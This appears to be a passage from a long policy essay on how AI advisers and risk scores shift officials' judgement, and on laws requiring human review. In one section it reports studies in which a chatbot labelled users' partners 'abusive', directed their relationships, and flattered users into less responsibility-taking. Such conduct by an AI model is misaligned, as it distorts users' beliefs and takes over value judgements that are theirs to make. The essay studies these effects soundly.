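*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 models from American, Chinese, Russian, Arab, European and Israeli organisations. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its description and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They used this indirect method because models answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, and a small change in wording can change the answer.

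The researchers had also labelled each public figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, so they could see which positions a model tended to favour. Western models were relatively positive about people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights. American models working in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more highly than Chinese models working in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more highly, with some exceptions. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured people associated with progressive causes, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, favoured those who stood for national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

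This supports premise 1, since choosing a supplier also means choosing a set of judgements. The language of the question mattered as well as the developer, so the same model could lean one way in Arabic and another in English. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify the causes, because most developers publish too little about how they build their models. Evidence from open models, which outsiders can examine at different stages of training, suggests that much of the slant towards a developer's own country arises in the later stages, when the developer shapes how the model answers.

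Each model rated its own writing, which weakens the method. If a Chinese and an American model wrote identical descriptions of an activist but rated their tone differently, they would appear to disagree about the activist. The models also date from 2024, although *Prompt Governance?* (2026) cites a version of the study that a journal published in January 2026. And a model's view of Edward Snowden doesn't show how it would advise Ruth about a late form. An agency would have to test that by giving several models the same file and the same question from the kind of case it handles.

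### Learning a system's bias

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested premise 2. None of the main experiments used a language model, but they show how a system's bias can pass to its users.

In the first, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sad, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "sad" 65 per cent of the time.

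Training a model to be accurate can be enough to make it exaggerate a bias in this way. Suppose the model finds nothing in the faces that predicts people's answers, and 53 per cent of those answers are "sad". Answering "sad" every time matches 53 per cent of them, while answering "sad" for a random 53 per cent of the groups matches only about 50 per cent. The researchers confirmed this by training the model on random answers with the same slight tilt, after which it labelled every group "sad". Officials' past decisions are also inconsistent, so a model trained on them could turn a slight prejudice into a strong one.

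Another 50 people then worked with the biased model. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they had called about 50 per cent of the groups of faces sad. In the last block of trials, 61 per cent of their first answers were "sad". They gave these answers before seeing the model's, so they had picked up its bias and were applying it to new cases. The Dane County bail trial could not have detected this kind of carry-over.

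People who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased, partly because those answers were less biased and partly because they were labeled as human. When the researchers presented the model's answers as another person's, participants still learned the bias, but to a lesser degree.

In a further experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots on a screen went from left to right. A biased program overestimated by about 25 percentage points, and people who worked only with that program came to overestimate by about 5 points on their own. Working with an accurate program similarly made people's own estimates more accurate, and they kept improving with practice. Participants said the accurate program had influenced them more, although the two had influenced them equally.

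The researchers also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, participants picked the white man 32 per cent of the time before seeing some of these pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. The figure barely changed in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

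These are all changes in belief or perception. Someone who expects a financial manager to be a white man hasn't necessarily come to think that one should be. The tests also took place during the experiment or directly after it, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish whether the bias lasts.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Opinions on public questions are closer to values. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. They could accept its suggestions word by word. For half of its users, the assistant had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good, and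 for the other half, why it is bad.

People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in a given sentence that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes writing five sentences.

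In a survey after the task, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. Each assistant moved the average answer by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The two assistants moved answers in opposite directions, so the shift can't have come simply from using an assistant.

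Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Among those whose view the suggestions contradicted, 30 per cent called them unbalanced and more than half called them balanced and reasonable. Among those whose view the suggestions matched, 10 per cent noticed the imbalance.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new arguments explain the whole shift, because people's writing leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence instead of moving gradually. They suggest that people may infer their opinions partly from what they have written. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI put less effort into recalling their own ideas and more into judging and extending the ideas it offers. If Ruth worked this way, she would ask whether the paragraph in front of her is good enough instead of asking what matters in the file.

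*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people, for which the researchers registered their predictions in advance. In a later survey, participants' attitudes had again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests in schools and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

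These topics involve values, but an opinion about the death penalty also depends on factual beliefs, such as whether it deters murder, so someone who turns against it may have changed their values or their beliefs. The surveys also don't show that a changed opinion lasts, since Jakesch's participants answered theirs in the same sitting. The researchers had also picked social media as a topic because few people have entrenched views on it. A caseworker who has decided hundreds of claims may have views that are harder to change. She also knows that she writes her letters on the agency's behalf, so she may not treat their contents as evidence of what she believes. On the other hand, she might write forty letters a week, and that repetition could increase the effect on her views.

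The experiments also show that an agency could easily slant a model's output without changing the model. One line of hidden text was enough to make GPT-3 favor one side. In a government tool, the agency's staff or a contractor would write that line, and an instruction to "explain why the claim does not meet the criteria" would have much the same effect as the one in the experiments.

### Value judgements in real conversations

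*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that people had chosen to have with the chatbot Claude, whereas experiments assign people an assistant and a topic. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team used software to classify the conversations without showing anyone the raw text, and looked for three risks: that a user would come away with false beliefs, let the chatbot make a moral judgement for them, or let it take over a decision that depended on their values.

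Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot could seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The risks were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships and health. In some conversations, the chatbot called someone the user had described "toxic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what mattered to the user. In others, it wrote entire romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. A few users came back and expressed regret, saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent.

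These rates measure the potential for harm, because transcripts seldom show what a person valued beforehand or did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and that people can lose a skill without losing the ability to act on their values. In the feedback that users sent to Anthropic, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. But the people who send feedback may have changed, and the researchers do not claim to know the cause.

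The low rate can't be applied directly to government offices. Many people use Claude for technical work, which rarely involves moral judgement of a person, whereas a child-protection worker might ask several times a day whether a parent's behaviour amounts to neglect. But that worker also has a legal test to apply, colleagues to consult and no personal stake in the answer, which should make her less likely to hand over the judgement. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reserves the word "delegation" for cases where someone acts on a model's answer with little checking or thought. It notes that most research has asked people about their use of AI or their willingness to rely on it, and hasn't yet shown that delegation in this sense is widespread.

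### Right and wrong answers about food assistance

The best evidence from public services concerns accuracy. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) studied caseworkers who help people apply for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme formerly known as food stamps. The caseworkers worked for non-profits in Los Angeles and had about four years' experience on average. The study did not include the government eligibility workers who decide the applications.

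Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about difficult but realistic cases. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which only elderly or disabled clients can do. A randomly chosen group of 31 caseworkers worked without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had stored a right and a wrong suggestion for each question in advance, instead of running a model during the test, so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy at between 53 and 100 per cent.

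Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49 per cent of the answers right. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right between 53 and 73 per cent of the time, scored 57 per cent. Those with the most accurate, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, scored 76 per cent.

The averages don't show how caseworkers did when the chatbot was wrong. The first three columns of figures below cover the 35 questions on which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. If the chatbot is right with probability *c*, caseworkers will score *c* × (their score with a right suggestion) + (1 − *c*) × (their score with a wrong one). The last column, calculated from the other three, gives the value of *c* at which this equals their score with no suggestion.

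| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy the chatbot needs in order to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

A chatbot that was right 85 per cent of the time on every kind of question would raise scores by about 37 points on hard questions and about 2 points on easy ones. The figures for easy questions are rough because they are based on only four questions. Still, they suggest that an agency could do harm by offering advice from a chatbot on routine matters that its staff already understand.

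That 85 per cent is realistic. Nava, a company that builds software for public services, had made a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and it answered 85 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. It also answered a subset of them in open-ended form and got 76 per cent right.

The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They followed its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time whatever its quality, and the suggestions saved them no time. Many accepted wrong answers to questions they could have answered alone. They also rejected correct answers, so even people with a perfect chatbot got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right.

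In an office, correcting a chatbot may also take extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more errors than those who only had to mark the errors. The Home Office's demand for reasons might similarly discourage caseworkers from rejecting a recommendation. Bonuses for accuracy made no consistent difference. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more mistakes.

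Neither study measured values. Every SNAP question had one correct answer, and the caseworkers had no reason to weigh a client's need against anything else. When the researchers changed a client's age or gender in ways that didn't affect the answer, accuracy stayed about the same, with or without suggestions. But at work, caseworkers also choose how firmly to encourage a hesitant pensioner to apply, and a chatbot that described the programme as a last resort could influence that choice even if it stated every rule correctly.

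No field study has yet measured whether officials' values change after they work with a language model. Such a study would need to give officials a test like Green and Chen's before they start using the model and again afterward.

### Changes that improve an official's judgement

Advice is meant to change people's minds in some cases. Suppose Ruth learns from a language model that the mother was in hospital, which she had missed on page nine of the file, and decides against the penalty. The advice has improved her decision without changing her values. Now suppose she also learns from the model that a penalty would leave the children short of food, and realises that she has been giving too little thought to children in cases like this. That is a value effect, but a good supervisor might have had the same effect on her, and nobody would call it a failure of oversight.

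Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno similarly argue that AI advice can provide expertise where no professional is available or affordable, and can show people alternatives they would not have considered. Whether it helps depends on what it replaces. The SNAP caseworkers had to cover a dozen or more programmes, and without help they got half the questions wrong. For a client who would otherwise have lost a deduction, a fallible chatbot may be much better than a well-meaning person's guess.

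One way to tell learning from manipulation is to ask whether Ruth would still accept the change if she knew how it had come about. She probably would if the model had shown her a page of the file, but she might not if a contractor had told it to stress deadlines. Most of Jakesch's participants couldn't have applied this test, because they didn't know the assistant was taking sides. An agency could make the test easier by having the model give the best case for each outcome, though the agency would need to check that both were equally well argued.

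Even a good adviser can cause problems if everyone uses the same one. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people's decisions go wrong together. If a caseworker and the colleague who handles appeals have different blind spots, the colleague may notice what the caseworker missed. If both ask the same model, the colleague may only repeat the first decision. But caseworkers who share a manual and an office already have some blind spots in common, and an outside model might reveal some of them.

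### Training the next model on users' approval

Under Premise 3, people changed by a tool go on to shape its replacement. Users of a risk score usually do this by sitting on a committee, but users of a language model can do it by clicking a thumbs-up button, because developers still train models partly on which answers people prefer.

Sharma and colleagues found that chatbot users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, moral judgements or actions. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that learns to predict which answers people will like and is used to train chatbots. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes chose the riskier of two responses. Users may always have liked being told what to do, so these findings don't show that the chatbot changed their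 standards.

A study by Myra Cheng and colleagues comes closer to linking the two. According to a summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, chatbots that flatter people can make them less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, and can also make them trust and prefer the chatbot more. An official who asks a chatbot whether she treated a claimant fairly, and always hears that she did, might become less careful and give the tool a better review.

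Officials' writing may also become training data. If Ruth's office uses a model to draft its decisions, and a later model learns from those decisions, a data feedback loop and feedback to users become hard to separate. Developers can respond to the data feedback loop by removing machine-written text from the training data, but Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that this can't restore the independence of the people who write the rest. If Ruth had learned to put deadlines first, the next model would learn to do the same even from letters she wrote by herself.

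## Laws that require a person to review the decision

Suppose Ruth works in an EU country and a language model drafts the letter she sends to cut the mother's benefit. Under data protection law, the mother's rights depend on how much of the decision was Ruth's. If the model effectively decided alone, the law restricts the decision and may entitle the mother to have a person review it. If Ruth read the file and made up her own mind, those rules don't apply. This distinction assumes that Ruth can still judge the case independently after reading the model's draft.

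### What the main rules require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

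An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every output without reading it. European regulators therefore advise that human involvement must be meaningful, not a token gesture. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A risk score that officials nearly always follow might fall under Article 22 for the same reason, even if an official signs each decision.

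The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing that must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful. The Act also makes it easier to automate decisions fully. Organisations can generally do so if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

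Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal agencies' systems, whether they assist officials or replace them. Agencies rate each system's likely impact on a four-level scale. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision and the process must include specific points for human intervention, according to the 2021 text quoted in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022).

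Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It also explicitly requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two people must separately confirm some facial recognition matches, though the law can exempt police and immigration authorities.

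These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their regulators. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment, policing, migration and the courts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). They start on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The original Act made an exception for older systems intended for public authorities, which had to comply by August 2030 even if their design didn't change.

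The same amendment weakened a general duty to train staff. According to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026), organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee any particular level of it. The amendment kept the stricter rule on the competence of people who oversee high-risk systems.

Unlike the GDPR, the AI Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs. It would not have covered Robodebt's income averaging, because people wrote every rule the software applied.

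All these rules concern what a reviewer must be able to do, but none sets a minimum share of wrong decisions that reviewers must catch.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Ben Green, whose experiment with Yiling Chen tested how risk scores change decisions, surveyed 41 policy documents on human review. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about risk scores used in American courts and child protection.

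Twenty of the documents restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another fourteen rely on officials' discretion. Allegheny County, for example, stresses that its tool doesn't dictate screening decisions and that supervisors have full discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the term precisely, but Green finds three conditions in them. Reviewers must understand how the system works, consider all the relevant information without depending on the system's output, and be free to disagree with it.

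Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably review automated decisions. Reviewers who can override a system often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations of how a system works can make people trust its mistakes more, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the system's output. In London, police officers reviewing live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

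He also sees a contradiction when an agency adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. Finding those mistakes can be harder for them than making the prediction themselves.

This argument depends on the system being better than the reviewer. In the Dane County bail trial, replacing the judge with the risk score would have made decisions less accurate. Reviewers may also know things the system doesn't, like the Allegheny workers who had heard the original call, a case Green acknowledges. And some overrides that look like mistakes may serve another lawful aim, as when a judge correctly predicts that a defendant is high-risk but releases him so he can keep his job.

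Still, human review can easily do harm even when reviewers catch many mistakes. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of mistakes only when

*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong decisions and overturns 10 per cent of correct ones. For every 1,000 decisions:

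| System's error rate | Mistakes before review | Corrected | Added | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 95 | 125 |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 80 | 200 |
| 40% | 400 | 160 | 60 | 300 |

This reviewer reduces the number of mistakes when the system is inaccurate but increases it when the system is accurate. That fits Green's advice that if an agency doesn't trust a system without frequent overrides, it should fix the system or stop using it. But the table gives every mistake equal weight. If the reviewer's corrections spare people from wrongful detention while the added mistakes only delay paperwork, the review may be worthwhile even for the system with a 5 per cent error rate.

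### Who gets the blame

Green also argues that requiring human review makes flawed systems look acceptable. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court knew the score could be wrong or biased, but it relied on judges' discretion to deal with this and required that the score come with a list of warnings. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because it concluded that the judge would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use one that may only confirm what judges would have chosen anyway.

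Human review can also change who answers for a mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

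Green applies the idea to Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man because of a mistaken facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The investigation was careless, but the chief had also said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

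People can also blame the tool. The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone hides their responsibility by handing a decision to a technology, which makes it hard for others to demand an explanation. If Ruth's manager tells the mother that the computer recommended the penalty, that is agency laundering, whereas saying that Ruth signed the letter makes her the crumple zone. Either way, the manager avoids explaining why the agency bought the software or gave Ruth four minutes per file.

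An agency can defend the same system both as objective and as merely advisory. According to Green, Austria's public employment service promoted its jobseeker algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics raised concerns, it called the algorithm just a second opinion that staff would review.

These cases show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. A recommendation can also shield the operator from blame, as it seems to have done for Kentucky's judges. An official may therefore be safest agreeing with the system unless its mistake is as obvious as the one in Detroit. Removing the human reviewer would not necessarily lead to more scrutiny of the system either. Robodebt removed most manual checks, and its managers still avoided questions about whether it was lawful.

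### Reviewing a discriminatory system

Several larger experiments have tested whether reviewers correct a biased system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. They then presented these people as applicants to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had added well or repaid generously.

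About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third saw grades from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair system and the discriminatory one, and didn't follow either very closely. Even when the grades clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. The grades still affected their choices between men and women. People working without either system somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The fair system did not reduce bias over nationality.

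The professionals had also stated their own preferences before they chose, and these influenced their choices about as strongly with either system as without one. Suppose Anna prefers male applicants and Bruno prefers female ones. Without AI, Anna picks a man over a woman 60 per cent of the time and Bruno does so 40 per cent of the time. A system that favours men raises these figures to 65 and 45. It has influenced both of them equally and left the gap between them unchanged, although Anna seems to follow it more readily because she already preferred men.

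This result counts against a general shift in values. The gap between Anna and Bruno should have shrunk if people had adopted the system's aims in place of their own, and grown if the system had made them feel free to act on their prejudices. But the researchers measured preferences only once, before the choices, and each person made just 12 choices. The result also can't rule out a change in values that moved everyone by the same amount, though a more ordinary explanation for a uniform shift is that people took the grades as evidence that men would perform better.

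In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the system. A government reviewer is in a similar position because she works for the agency whose decision she is supposed to check.

### Dutch civil servants after the childcare benefits affair

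*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined sitting on a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a short written assessment from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The researchers told a random half that an algorithm had produced the score and the other half that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 per cent accurate.

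The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide which to trust. These are the shares who followed the score and dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher:

| Participants | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

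The differences among members of the public could easily be due to chance, and civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias, which they treated as a tendency to trust an algorithm more than a person who gives the same advice, and conclude that there is no evidence of it in any of the three experiments.

These results suggest that officials don't automatically defer to a score, but the task was easier than most human review. Participants who rejected the score could rely on another professional's opinion, and they made only one decision, so they had no time to get used to the tool. The task also had no correct answer, so it can't show whether people would override a score when they should.

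The second and third experiments also tested selective adherence. For half the participants, the lowest-scoring teacher had a common Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one. Among members of the public of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6 per cent when she had the Dutch one. Most of the gap came from people who thought consultants rather than an algorithm had produced the score. In that group the figures were 12.9 and 6.2 per cent, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 per cent in the algorithm group.

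The sample was too small to show that the two groups differed. Even the overall gap was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction. The experiment therefore provides modest evidence that people use advice selectively, but none that an algorithm makes this worse.

The civil servants, by contrast, dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name less often (5.0 per cent of the time) than the one with the Dutch name (8.3 per cent). They took part in February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare benefits affair had brought down the Dutch government. About a third of them mentioned the affair when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the affair had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. But the survey panel had links to the government, so some participants may have given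 the answer they thought was acceptable.

One result supports the first explanation for their distrust of the algorithm. Among civil servants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent followed the consultants, a difference that could be due to chance. If the affair changed how officials treat a score, a public scandal may affect reviewers more than the tool itself does. We can't tell from the experiment how long the effect lasted.

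### Correcting a score that is clearly wrong

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave reviewers a task with a correct answer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with a score of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of its five answers were right. Four answers were right in the harsh version, so the fair mark was 8, and only one was right in the lenient version, where the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI grader and asked the teachers what mark the work deserved.

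In the harsh version, teachers' marks averaged 1.38 points from the fair mark when the 5 came from a colleague and 1.58 points when it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent. In the lenient version, the label made no clear difference.

The effect is small, but it occurred in the cases where a person most needs the reviewer's help. If a system wrongly refuses a benefit, the claimant loses money, while a system that is too generous mostly costs the agency. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, which real reviewers seldom have, and it made the fair mark easy to work out. Even so, they left sizeable errors in place, no matter who had supposedly given the score.

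The explanation for the effect is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of it to teachers seeing the harsh AI grader as competent, but they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions. The teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. One of the researchers said in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

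### Loss of skill

Reviewers also have to stay good at the work they check. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the everyday practice operators need for the rare times they must step in.

A much-discussed recent study of this problem comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021, and published their results in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. The 19 doctors were experienced, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after:

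| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 1.6 to 10.5 points. The researchers suggest that doctors who regularly use the software may become less focused and motivated when they work without it.

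Critics pointed out that the centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have differed. The last row of the table shows that detection with AI was lower than detection without AI had been before the software arrived, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Something other than lost skill may therefore have reduced detection in the later period.

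Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen, a change in attention rather than skill. To find out, researchers would need to remove the software for several months and see whether detection recovered.

The comparison with government offices is loose. Spotting an adenoma on a moving image is a different skill from applying benefit rules or judging a parent's explanation, and it may fade at a different rate. Doctors can also learn from laboratory tests whether a growth was an adenoma, while Ruth may never find out that she wrongly refused a claim, so a decline in her judgement could go unnoticed for longer. And officials can do poor work unaided to begin with, as the food-assistance caseworkers did.

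An agency can't tell whether its reviewers have lost skill unless it tested them before introducing the system. The AI Act's competence rule could lead agencies to run such tests, but an agency might also try to meet it with a course on how the software works. That course would not show whether Ruth can still decide a difficult claim without help.

### Which legal assumptions survive

The evidence supports the assumption that a person will sometimes disagree with the system. Allegheny's call workers, Swedish employment caseworkers and the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment all sometimes went against their systems' advice. A law that keeps an official in the process therefore often changes the outcome.

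Reviewers can be expected to disagree in the right cases only under some conditions. Allegheny's workers, who seemed to notice wrong scores, could check them against the call and the family's records. The food-assistance caseworkers, who often accepted wrong answers, had little to check them against beyond their own knowledge. The caseworkers were free to reject any suggestion, so authority to override does not explain the difference between the two groups.

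Article 14's provision on automation bias is based on the idea that awareness of the bias helps people resist it. The evidence for this is weak, since the professionals who knew that their system could lead them to discriminate were still influenced by it. The Dutch civil servants were more sceptical, but they had just seen a real scandal, and a line in a training manual is unlikely to have the same effect.

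The laws also assume that reviewers keep their own standards while using the system. The hiring and lending experiment supports this assumption over 12 choices, but Green and Chen's loans experiment is evidence against it. Neither experiment followed people for years, so legislators have little evidence about officials who work with a system throughout their careers.

The right to contest a decision depends less on these assumptions if the person who hears the case doesn't use the system. Members of Australia's benefits tribunal, who did not use Robodebt, overturned some of its debts. But this kind of review starts only after the harm is done, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for it.

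## Oversight that measures how the tool changes its users

Green proposes a safeguard, which he calls institutional oversight, that starts much earlier than an appeal. An agency would have to justify a system in writing, show that its planned human review works, and get public approval before any official used the system on a real case. He would require this only for high-stakes decisions.

### Approval before use

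The agency first has to explain why it should use the system at all. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the agency assesses how much the decision depends on discretion and how trustworthy the system is. A trustworthy system has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness at the specific task, predicts an outcome that the agency can measure properly, and is open to inspection. The standard rises with the harm a mistake could do. Whether staff trust the system doesn't count, because people often trust bad systems and distrust good ones.

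| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy system** | Officials decide, with help from the system only if research shows a benefit | Officials decide alone |
| **More trustworthy system** | The system makes most or all of the decision | Officials decide, with help from the system only if research shows a benefit |

If officials will work with the system, the agency has to test them together. It would first run online experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap and can expose problems, and then repeat the most promising versions with practitioners. It could adopt the system only if the tests suggested that officials decide better with it and can do the checking expected of them. It would also need a plan to monitor officials afterwards, since their use of a tool can change over time, as it did in Kentucky.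 Green found no policy that required such tests before adoption.

The agency then publishes its case for review. For cities, Green points to a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. State and federal agencies could use the "notice and comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them.

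In Amsterdam, this would have brought the choice of fairness measure to the city council much earlier. It might have done less to stop Robodebt, because the Cabinet proposal misdescribed how the scheme would assess income. Reviewers therefore need the power to check what an agency tells them.

The table could also lead agencies to reject useful tools. Child-protection screening needs a lot of discretion, and the large Colorado county's model predicted removals rather than maltreatment. An agency using the table could reasonably have concluded that officials should decide alone, and then nobody would have run the trial in which injuries fell.

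### Agencies, courts and benefit recipients

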